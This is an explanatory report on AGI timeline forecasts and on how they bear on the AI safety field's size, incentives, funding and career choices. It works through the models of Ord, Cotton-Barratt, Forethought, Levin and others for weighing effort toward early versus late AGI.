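# AGI Timelines and the Careers, Funding and Organisations of AI Safety

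## What are AGI timelines, and who in AI safety has something riding on them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people can. Experts disagree about when it will arrive, and the size of their disagreement is hard to measure because they set different thresholds for what counts as AGI. AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. The date matters to people in the field who are deciding whether to start a five-year doctorate, or whether a foundation should spend its money now or invest it. Many of them also have salaries, grants or shares whose value depends on how soon others think AGI is coming. Beliefs about the date shape careers and budgets, which may in turn influence those beliefs.

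Some forecasters prefer to ask about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale, whether or not it meets a definition of AGI. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from early 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that AI would reach this threshold if, for example, it could take over from humanity if misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), or if it had made half of all people permanently unemployable. Ord thinks this is the point that matters for career planning, because most plans need to produce results before it, and the upheaval would disrupt plans that take longer.

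### A timeline is a distribution

In AI safety, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. Write F(t) for the probability that AGI arrives by date t. People usually quote the median, the date at which F(t) reaches 50%. But a project that needs until date t to produce results has a 1 − F(t) chance of producing them before AGI arrives, and the median alone is not enough to calculate that chance.

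In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, had a median forecast of 2030 for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Ord, writing for Forethought, splits the same distribution by US presidential term: 28% for the term ending in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. Suppose a researcher who accepts these numbers is choosing between a project that will bear fruit in January 2029 and one that will take until January 2033. The first has a 28% chance of coming too late and the second has a 37% chance of coming in time, so a sensible person might well choose the second if it were good enough. The median alone would make the first look safe and the second look pointless.

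People also sort each other by whether they have "short" or "long" timelines. Short now means AGI arriving within about five years, and long means fifteen years or more. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, short timelines meant something like ten to twenty years.

### Where the estimates stand

The earliest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a stricter standard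 than AGI, before 2028.

A report by the evaluation group METR influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so much depends on an uncertain number. Still, extrapolations from other data gave similar dates. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated by AI pointed to late 2027, and self-reported gains in staff productivity pointed to mid-2028, though self-reports may be too high.

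A panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, polled in April and May 2026, gave a much later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, said 2047.

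The "if" is easy to lose. Multiplying through gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039, so the date at which the experts' odds reach even is somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough, since medians from a group do not multiply exactly.)

The two forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions and partly because the panel answered half a year earlier. The panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. When the survey opened, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a human expert about 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. By 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and while it was still running, METR had measured 3.1 hours, which was most of the increase the experts expected by the end of the year. This is only one benchmark, so it cannot settle a question about the whole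 economy.

Other estimates fall in between. In a February 2026 survey, leaders of the AI safety field gave a median of 2033 for AI that can automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and at least doubles the rate of scientific progress, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord kept to 2038 but would not rule out arrival within nine months.

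Wording alone can move a forecast by decades, judging by *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. It asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. These ought to be nearly the same event, but the first group's answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the second group's gave 2116. Even for the question about tasks, people who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The forecasts are now out of date, but wording still matters, and anyone who wants an early or late answer has plenty of room to choose a question that will produce it.

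### The people and their employers

The AI safety field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from an estimated 400 in 2022. That is growth of 40% a year, but some of it comes from the later count covering more organisations. Curves fitted to the data since 2010 give annual growth of 21% for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff.

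Even the estimate of 1,100 is probably too low. Its compiler looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then guessed intuitively how many people each organisation had. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, also puts the field at over a thousand people by 2025, up from a few dozen in 2017. Yet it credits one training organisation, BlueDot Impact, with nearly 1,000 former students now in full-time AI safety jobs. Both numbers can be right only if BlueDot taught almost everyone in the field, the field has grown sharply since the first count, or the two counts define the field differently.

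Its employers are of several kinds:

- **Nonprofits** such as METR and Redwood Research, which test AI models or study how to control them, mostly on grant money.
- **Universities**, usually a professor with a handful of doctoral students.
- **Government institutes**. The UK's AI Security Institute, with about 75 people on this count, was the largest single employer in 2025.
- **Safety teams inside frontier AI companies**, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

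The company teams are the hardest to count. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 105 people at those three companies, 25 of them at OpenAI. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson also made a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports her figure as 373 people at those companies and xAI, about 200 of them at OpenAI. A gap that large must come mostly from different definitions of safety work. Even by Olson's higher count, safety staff make up only 3.4% of the four companies' employees.

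Demand for AI safety staff has kept rising. LinkedIn's chief executive reported a 91% increase in AI safety job adverts over the year to October 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026). However, that category includes jobs, such as child-safety policy, that few people in the field would consider AI safety work.

Work at all these employers divides into direct work, meaning research, policy or company work meant to reduce AI risk now, and field-building, meaning recruiting and training people and setting up institutions so that more work can happen later. 80,000 Hours, itself a field-building organisation, argues that an hour of field-building can enable many hours of direct work. It also cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, along with 300 on other tracks.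 Together they are roughly twice as many people as a count of the whole field found a year earlier, and nearly all of them are about to make a career decision in which the date of AGI matters.

### What each of them could gain or lose

How soon AGI arrives determines whether a researcher's work is finished in time to be useful, and how soon people expect it to arrive can determine whether anyone pays for that work.

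Researchers whose skills are worth most inside AI safety do better when donors and employers feel urgency. They also have past decisions to defend. Someone who dropped out of a doctorate because they thought there was no time to finish it would look foolish if AGI turned out to be twenty years away, while someone in the fourth year of a doctorate has reason to hope it is far off. Field-builders have more at stake than most because, according to 80,000 Hours, their experience is relatively weak career capital (skills, credentials and contacts that make a person more useful later) outside AI safety.

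Grantmakers spend other people's money, so the date AGI arrives has little effect on their personal wealth, but it does affect the size of the budget they can argue for and how their record will look. A grantmaker who spent fast because they expected AGI by 2028 will seem far-sighted if it arrives by then and reckless if it doesn't, while one who held money back risks seeming too cautious if it does.

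AGI timelines can affect whether a nonprofit survives, especially if one or two donors supply most of its income. Belief that AGI is near strengthens this year's fundraising appeals. But a donor who expects AGI in 2027 has little reason to fund a nonprofit that trains undergraduates, because its students need time to become useful. Ord warns that if years pass without transformative effects, the public may dismiss the people who predicted them, along with their ideas about risk.

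Employees of AI companies often hold equity (shares or rights to shares), which tends to be worth more when investors expect powerful AI soon, so they have a financial reason to welcome early dates. They may also have a psychological reason to prefer later ones, because an employee who thinks AGI is both imminent and dangerous has to explain, at least to themselves, why they are helping to build it.

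### Two questions that are easy to confuse

An engineer on a company's safety team might turn down a university post because they believe AGI will probably arrive by 2029. To judge whether that belief justifies the choice, one can compare what the two jobs would achieve given the engineer's probabilities. How the engineer arrived at those probabilities does not matter for this comparison.

Another question is whether a stake in the choice produced the belief, or whether the same engineer, with the same evidence, would still have said 2029 after five years at a university and with no shares. Analysing the two jobs cannot answer this, because it is a question about causes. The engineer might have formed the belief by motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence to favour a conclusion one has reason to want, and then acted on it sensibly. Or the belief might be honest and well founded but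 not justify the choice, for example because the university post would have done more good even if AGI came in 2029.

People who already expect AGI soon have more reason to join a company. So if company staff expect it sooner than professors do, the difference could be a selection effect, and it doesn't by itself show that taking the job changed anyone's mind.

Even if a stake did produce the belief, the belief may still be true, because when AGI arrives does not depend on why anyone predicted it. Bias does change how much a listener learns from the prediction. Suppose a listener has a 30% credence that AGI is near and hears a forecaster say that it is. If this forecaster would say so 90% of the time when AGI is near and 20% of the time when it is far, Bayes' rule takes the listener to 66%. If a stake raises the 20% to 60%, the listener should go only to 39%. A forecaster who would say "near"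 whatever the facts leaves the listener at 30%. The bias is not evidence that AGI is far away in any of these cases, though critics sometimes treat it that way.

The AI Futures Project does advocacy as well as forecasting. The post that predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 also called for an urgent pause or slowdown in frontier development, and a later date would have weakened that call. Readers may reasonably discount the project's forecasts somewhat. But Lifland and colleagues set out their data and methods, so others can check the extrapolations without trusting anyone's motives. Kokotajlo's forecast dates also moved later in the years after 2023, then earlier in 2026, which a steady wish for early dates would not have produced.

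## Should effort go to the worlds where AGI comes soon or late?

Someone who is unsure when AGI will arrive still has to aim their work at some date. A plan for making today's models safer is most useful if AGI comes soon, whereas getting teenagers interested in AI safety helps only if it comes late. Even a fairly unlikely date can deserve most of the effort, because the same hour of work may do far more good in one possible future (or "world", as people in the field say) than in another.

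### The value of an hour depends on its date

In July 2014 Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, described five factors that make labour worth more at some times than at others. (Existential risks threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.)

One reason to wait is nearsightedness: people see a threat more clearly as it gets closer, so they waste less effort on the wrong work. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find out afterwards that the danger came from something else, that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

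The other factors are reasons to start early. Course setting means working out which problems deserve attention and moving people on to them, and doing this sooner wastes less effort. Self-improvement is any lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do. A degree is the standard example, and it is worth more early in a career because there are more years left to use it. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys twice as much work after two or three decades, and recruiting can increase labour faster than that until the most receptive people have joined. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting might well produce a hundred later hours, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

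Serial depth matters when work has to happen in sequence, as when builders must finish one storey before they start the next, so hiring more people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this factor, because examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years was enough.

Ord concluded that the field should spend the following decade mostly on setting its course, building skills and growing, and should leave most research on specific risks until later. He made exceptions, such as for early research to find out whether a risk was credible or to win over academics.

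Ord based this advice on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, then about 25 years away. The ranking changes if AGI is only five years off, because recruiting has little time to compound. Nearsightedness is also a weaker objection, because the systems that matter will probably look much like today's.

### Diminishing returns favour the early worlds

A year later, *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gave a reason to start some of the research at once. If AGI comes soon, few people will have worked on safety by then, so each of them will have done a larger share of the total than if it comes late, after many others have had the chance to help.

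The model starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose it might take anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years to solve, with each tenfold range equally likely. Raising the total from 10 to 100 researcher-years then adds 33 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds another 33 points but takes ten times as much extra work. In general the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, x:

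P(success) = a + b ln x

One more unit of work therefore adds b/x. Its expected value is pb/x, where p is the probability that AGI arrives at the date in question.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives in 5 years and an 80% chance that it arrives in 20, and that the field stays the same size. The field will have done 5 years of work by the time AGI arrives in the first case and 20 in the second. Since 0.2/5 = 0.8/20, an extra hour aimed at the early date is worth as much as one aimed at the late date, even though the late date is four times as likely.

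If the field changes size, the balance shifts. The table keeps the same probabilities and measures work in years at the field's present size.

| Change in the field's size | Total work if AGI comes in 5 years | Total work if AGI comes in 20 years | Value of an hour for the early date, relative to the late date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks 10% a year | 4.1 | 8.8 | 0.5 |
| None | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Grows 10% a year | 6.1 | 57 | 2.3 |
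| Grows 21% a year | 7.6 | 211 | 6.9 |

The last row uses the growth rate of technical safety staff since 2010. If that rate continued, even a 3.5% chance of AGI in five years would deserve as much extra work as a 96.5% chance of AGI in twenty. These totals leave out past work, and counting it narrows the gap. A field that has always grown at 21% has already accumulated about 4.8 years' worth of work, which lowers the 6.9 to 4.4.

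Growth is not guaranteed either. One suggestion in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, a discussion Daniel Kokotajlo opened in 2020, was that long timelines probably include an "AI winter", a period when interest in AI collapses. Late worlds would then be neglected too, and the top row of the table would apply.

The table also assumes that the field grows at the same rate whatever anyone does today. Cotton-Barratt's second model instead assumes that today's work causes the growth, so someone who makes the field 1% larger now keeps it 1% larger from then on. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether AGI comes in year 5 or year 20, so the size of the field doesn't affect the comparison. If people have done equal amounts of work on both problems so far, the comparison depends only on the probabilities, which favour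 the late date by four to one.

Changing this one assumption therefore moves the answer from seven to one in favour of the early date to four to one in favour of the late one. Which assumption fits depends on the job. An hour of recruiting mainly serves to enlarge the field, while an hour of testing a model probably does little to enlarge it. Cotton-Barratt accordingly thought that work on late AI was useful mainly for the attention and further work it would attract.

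Cotton-Barratt also collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defining "soon" as before about 2035 and "late" as the five decades after that. The median respondent thought that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as late, that present-day work was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon problem, and that ten times as much work would eventually go into the late one. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates direct work on the soon problem was worth about three times as much as direct work on the late one. The second model uses past work, and the late problem had received three times as much of it, so the result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the late problem.

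Individual answers varied so much that the medians mean little. Combining the most extreme answers in the first model gives results from 0.12 to 153. Cotton-Barratt drew only the weak conclusion that the field should pay more attention to the possibility of AI coming soon, and warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the results substantially.

### Probability times leverage

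Cotton-Barratt's model is a special case of a general rule, which is that a scenario's priority equals its probability times its leverage. Leverage is the good that a given unit of work or money does if AGI arrives at that time. With logarithmic returns it is b/x, but the size of the field is only one of the things that affect it. And because most plans do some good in several scenarios, the value of a plan is a sum over dates:

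V(plan) = Σ p(t) × L(plan, t)

In *What timelines to act on*, the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney says people have argued much more about p than about L, and lists reasons why leverage might be higher if AGI comes soon or if it comes late. Besides neglect, one reason to act on short timelines is that they are more predictable. If AGI comes in two years, it is fairly clear which companies will build it, by what methods and under which government, whereas for 2045 we can only guess.

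Option value is another reason to prepare for early AGI. Someone who does so and turns out to be wrong still has time to change plans, while someone who wrongly prepared for late AGI does not. Suppose a group of fixed size gives even odds to AGI in ten years and in twenty. If the first decade passes without AGI, the group will spend all of the second decade on the later date, so to give the two dates equal effort overall, it would have to spend all of the first decade on the early one. Delaney points out that this reasoning does not hold for projects such as community building, which need many years of sequential work and can't be rushed at the end.

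On the other side, many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. Some international agreements may need a long series of steps. If the Trump administration is less likely than most to listen to advocates of AI safety rules, those advocates may do better under a later president.

### Forethought's three scenarios

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill, tries to quantify part of this question. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research and development, a narrower milestone than AGI.

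If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, one of today's leading US companies will very likely build it, in a world much like the present one. Capabilities would probably rise very fast after that. The safety field would be rich, thanks to investments in AI companies, but would not have time to spend most of its money well. By 2035, China might be in front, and today's leading companies might have fallen behind. Governments and businesses would have had a decade to get used to AI, and capabilities would probably rise more slowly after AGI. By 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead. The safety field would have had twenty more years to think and gather resources, though it might have less access to whoever was building AGI.

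The note divides the possible benefits in two. Let S be the probability that humanity avoids an AI takeover, and let v be the value of the future if it does, on a scale from 0 (as bad as a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The expected value of the future is S × v. Work to prevent takeover raises S by ΔS, so its benefit is ΔS × v. Work to improve a future in which AI doesn't take over, such as stopping a small group from using AI to seize power, raises v by Δv, so its benefit is S × Δv.

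People who argue about leverage usually consider only ΔS, how much they could reduce the risk. But v also matters in the formula, because preventing a takeover is worth more if humanity then does something good with the future. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated v by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the ones above it.

| Probability of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
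|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power (fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything) | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection, or of bargaining between value systems | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
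| Product (v) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

MacAskill is far gloomier than Taylor about how good the future will be. That doesn't affect the choice between dates, which depends only on ratios, and there the two roughly agree. The future is worth about 30% more on the medium timeline than on the short one by Taylor's numbers, and about 50% more by MacAskill's. Both also put 2035 well ahead of 2045. (The note prints 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 figure, but the four inputs multiply to 0.16. That makes Taylor's 2035 future about 75% more valuable than the 2045 one, where the note has 93%.)

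These estimates are fragile. Forethought's note attributes the disadvantage of short timelines mainly to extreme concentration of power, yet that row alone would make the future only 5 to 8% more valuable on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one. Most of the gap comes from the rows on values and reflection. Less extreme concentration of power is also a factor in the row on values, but Taylor calls the numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill has particularly little confidence in the one on reflection.

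The low value of late futures depends heavily on China. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate every other country, if full automation comes in 2027, and a 50% chance if it comes in 2045. Taylor also thinks such a lead would end in extreme concentration of power about half the time. If China's chance stayed at 10% and the rest went to the United States, the probability of avoiding extreme concentration in 2045 would rise from 75% to about 90% under Taylor's other assumptions, and later dates would look better than earlier ones on that measure. Before they considered China's influence, Taylor and MacAskill expected longer timelines to come out ahead. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. They think the main lesson is that the calculation should include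 v.

If the 30–50% estimate is right, someone working to prevent takeover has more leverage on the 2027 timeline than on the 2035 one only if they could reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would need to cut it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 one. They would still have to multiply the value of each reduction by the probability of that timeline.

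Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policy staff who can start immediately meet this condition, because skilled people would be scarce on a short timeline. Funders probably don't, because money would not be scarce. New projects and staff take time to become useful, and if AGI arrived in 2027, there would be almost no way to spend tens of billions of dollars well. A later arrival would leave time to build organisations, and would make it more likely that donors have a period in which they can pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers that people still control. The note therefore advises direct workers to focus on the early end of a two-to-ten-year range, and funders on the late end.

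For people trying to improve a future without a takeover, the note recommends focusing on worlds where AGI is more than ten years away. S is probably higher on long timelines, since more people will have worked on the problem and the transition will probably be slower. However, the note also says that today's models may be unusually easy to make safe because they learn from human text, and later ones may work differently. It is unclear whether Δv rises or falls with time, because knowledge improves but the safety field may not stay as close to the leading companies as it is now.

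### Broad timelines, and a reply

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought. He argues that experts disagree so much that nobody should plan around a single date, and that people in AI safety probably undervalue work that takes five years or more to produce results.

Ord's main example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell, write and publish, including the wait for it to have an effect. With a 1-in-5 chance of transformative AI within five years, the book still has 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline, though Ord used to think it was too late to write another. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, in which case losing 20% of its value would not change the ranking.

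Direct work is also more valuable now because it is neglected, so the comparison depends on more than the deadline. Ord accepts this and thinks the gain is sometimes bigger than the loss from finishing too late. Allowing for both, Ord guesses that an option that takes five to ten years to produce results, and would otherwise be someone's best, remains the best about half the time.

The essay also argues that a late AGI would arrive in an unfamiliar world. By 2035 the US will have held two more presidential elections, the leading companies may have changed, and export controls may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry of its own. Anyone who takes late AGI seriously should rely less on plans that depend on who holds power today, and be less willing to compromise their principles to please those people.

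Ord wants governments and the public to prepare much more for early AGI, but suspects that the AI safety field has gone beyond hedging against early AGI and is betting on it. In a later interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that short-timeline work is more concrete and more neglected, and addresses the period when society is least prepared. Ord's preferred remedy is for different people to specialise in different AGI arrival dates.

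Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, accepted that timelines should be broad but replied that most people in the field should still focus on short ones. One reason was that Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Greenblatt also thinks work on early worlds has more leverage, because those worlds are riskier and more neglected and because it is easier to think practically about the near future. Finally, Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AGI comes late, and long-timeline work to be much less useful if AGI comes early.

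As a made-up example, suppose a short-timeline project does 10 units of good if AGI comes early, while a long-timeline project does 1 unit if it comes early and 12 if it comes late. If the short-timeline project is useless in the late case, it is the better choice only if the probability of early AGI is above 57%. If it keeps half its value, the threshold falls to 44%. Greenblatt's estimate of 50% lies between the two, so for someone who shares it, the better choice depends on how much of the short-timeline project's value remains if AGI comes late.

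In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) guessed that 1% to 30% of research on the language models of the day would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. In the example above, 30% transfer puts the threshold at 50%. Taylor and MacAskill, who are less keen on short timelines than Greenblatt, agree that besides producing findings, short-timeline work builds a community of researchers who can move on to other problems. Transfer can also be negative. A company might speed up frontier AI because it thinks AGI is coming soon anyway and wants to be the one to make it safe. If AGI was in fact far off, the company has used up time that everyone else needed.

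### What survives a change of assumptions

Models with logarithmic returns favour early work because they assume that the first units of effort achieve the most. That assumption is a poor fit for a problem on which small efforts achieve almost nothing. Cook and Corlouer instead assume that the probability of success, Q, follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the field becomes better prepared, which is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Its slope is proportional to Q(1 − Q), so it is steepest when Q is 50%.

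The answer to the earlier example, with a 20% chance of AGI in five years and an 80% chance in twenty, now depends on the field's chance of success in each case. If that chance is 1% in the early case and 50% in the late one, an extra unit of preparation is worth 25 times as much in the late case, or 100 times as much after weighting by probability. If it is instead 50% in the early case and 99% in the late one, the extra unit is worth about six times as much in the early case, after the same weighting.

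Two of Delaney's considerations describe these situations. "Firefighting" applies to people who think catastrophe is unlikely overall. For them, most of the danger comes from AGI arriving unusually early, so they should concentrate on that case. "Playing to your outs", a phrase from card games, applies to people who think catastrophe is very likely. They should consider the worlds where things go well anyway and, if AGI arrives late in those worlds, work on making late arrival go better. Two people with the same timelines can therefore have good reason to focus on different arrival dates if one thinks catastrophe is more likely.

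Using their own inputs, Cook and Corlouer found few cases in which someone who expects AGI soon should hold resources back for later. Holding back made sense only if success was currently unlikely, a few decades of preparation could reach the point where further effort sharply raises the odds of success, and other risks were low. They also found cases in which people who expect AGI late should act as if it were coming soon, mainly when influence over AI developers is essential but quickly fades or becomes expensive. However, their model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook set some of them after about five minutes' thought.

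The right overall split between early and late worlds thus depends on the field's growth, the shape of the success curve and geopolitics, all of which are uncertain. It is easier to work out how people should divide the work among themselves. Suppose a policy specialist inside an AI company would be as effective in the next five years as in twenty years' time, while a student would be five times as effective in twenty years' time. If they share the same beliefs about AGI, the probabilities and the slopes of the curve are the same for both and cancel out when we compare them. The value of focusing on the early date rather than the late one is therefore five times as high for the specialist as for the student, whatever those beliefs are. Delaney similarly advises people at frontier AI companies and in key government posts to concentrate on very short timelines, and secondary-school pupils to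 concentrate on longer ones, even if they all agree about when AGI is likely to come.

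## How do timelines change the choice between direct work, study and academia?

Someone entering AI safety can often start work immediately or spend years studying first. Studying makes their later work more effective but leaves fewer years to do it, so it is less worthwhile the sooner AGI comes. How much less depends on how long the training takes, how much it helps, and what they could have done instead.

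### Two years of study for a 40% gain

In *Timelines to what?*, Levin (2026) considers someone choosing between a two-year master's in public policy, starting in January 2027, and an entry-level policy job. (Trevor Levin makes AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, and is himself on leave from a master's.) He assumes that this person would achieve nothing while studying, and that the degree would then make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. After that, he assumes it would make no difference, because the rest of their CV would matter more.

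Suppose someone choosing between a job and a degree plans around a single median date for transformative AI, the end of 2033. Taking the job gives them seven years of work before then. Taking the degree first leaves five years, each worth 1.4 times as much, so the two options tie (5 × 1.4 = 7).

The same sum works for other training. If a course takes T years and raises yearly impact by a fraction g, it pays off only when the time available, H, is long enough:

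H > T(1 + 1/g)

For Levin's student, the threshold is 2 × (1 + 1/0.4), or seven years. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in a May 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, that a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive is worth it even with a five-year horizon. That is slightly too generous, because the trainee would do 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 years' worth of work instead of five. They would need a six-year horizon to break even.

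Planning around a single deadline is crude, though, because people will probably make the most important decisions about AI over many years, before and after any milestone. Levin therefore divides that importance among periods, using rough weights that Ryan Greenblatt endorsed in conversation: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. With these weights, the student loses 15 points by taking the degree and gains 0.4 × (25 + 20) = 18, so taking it is slightly better.

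Levin then adjusts for leverage by weighting work before 2029 by three and work after 2036 by one-third, because he expects early work to be more neglected and easier to target.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Product | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
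| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The student now loses 45 points by taking the degree and still gains only 18. They would end up with about 74% of the impact they could have had in the job.

If the first multiplier is m, the degree loses 15m and gains 18, so it is a net loss whenever m is above 1.2. The last row doesn't affect this because the degree makes no difference after 2036. Nobody has measured m. Levin got his 3 by "crudely repurposing" the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal Coefficient Giving survey from 2024, and says it may be totally wrong. Forethought estimates that the future is worth 30–50% more on a medium timeline, which would cut the 3 to between 2.0 and 2.3 for work on preventing an AI takeover. The degree would still be a net loss, but it would be worth taking for someone who thinks early and late work are about equally valuable.

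Other assumptions matter less. If the 40% gain were permanent, the break-even would rise to about 1.6, using Levin's low weight for the years after 2036. If his figure of 3 were kept, the degree would break even only if it doubled the student's yearly impact, or if the student did 60% of a normal job's work while studying.

### Picking a plan

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* offers a method for people with more than two options. It was a response to newcomers who came to believe in short timelines and dropped everything for urgent research, often without the experience to add much. The *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* method has four steps:

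1. Write down your credence that AGI arrives in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. Write down what you would do if you were certain of each date.
3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe.
4. Multiply each estimate by your credence in its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result (the "argmax").

The first date is now almost here, but the method works with any dates. Its flaw, if people follow it literally, is that it scores each plan only in the scenario it was made for. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 30% chance of coming early, 40% in the middle and 30% late. A job now would do 10 units of good in the early case and 6 in each of the others. A doctorate would do nothing in the early case, 12 in the middle one and 6 in the late one. The method gives the job 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the doctorate 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, so it picks the doctorate. But weighting all three cases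 by their probability and adding them up gives 7.2 for the job and 6.6 for the doctorate, so the job is the better choice.

The "~" in the title partly allows for this. People who dislike risk can combine plans, for example by choosing urgent research that also teaches skills they would need later. The post also warns readers not to adjust their probability estimates to suit a plan they already like.

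One commenter on the post objected that people overestimate how long it takes to become useful, since a few researchers, mostly people who already knew machine learning, had contributed within their first year. The same commenter thought it better to be one of 300 researchers in the field than one of 1,500, and the field has since grown most of the way from 300 to 1,500. Another commenter pointed out that some plans teach people more than others about when AGI is coming and what they are good at. People who plan as if the date were certain will undervalue this evidence, because someone certain of the date would have no use for it.

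An individual can't hedge as easily as a field can, because a half-finished doctorate is usually worth less than half as much as a completed one. Like Delaney, Todd thinks people should specialise by career stage. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that young people should mostly plan for AGI arriving in the medium term, while established people, who have less to gain from further training, can focus on the next few years. He guessed that someone with ten years in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate.

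Those gains are large compared with the drop in Levin's multipliers, which fall ninefold between the years before 2029 and the years after 2036. A tenfold gain in ability would roughly offset the lost leverage, and a hundredfold gain would far exceed it. But few graduates become senior officials, and the rest should expect a smaller gain.

Todd also suggests aiming for the year when a person's rising ability crosses the falling leverage of the work. Waiting another year helps as long as the gain in ability more than offsets the loss of leverage. If someone's ability is growing 25% a year and leverage is falling 15%, another year of preparation makes their work about 6% more valuable, since 1.25 × 0.85 ≈ 1.06.

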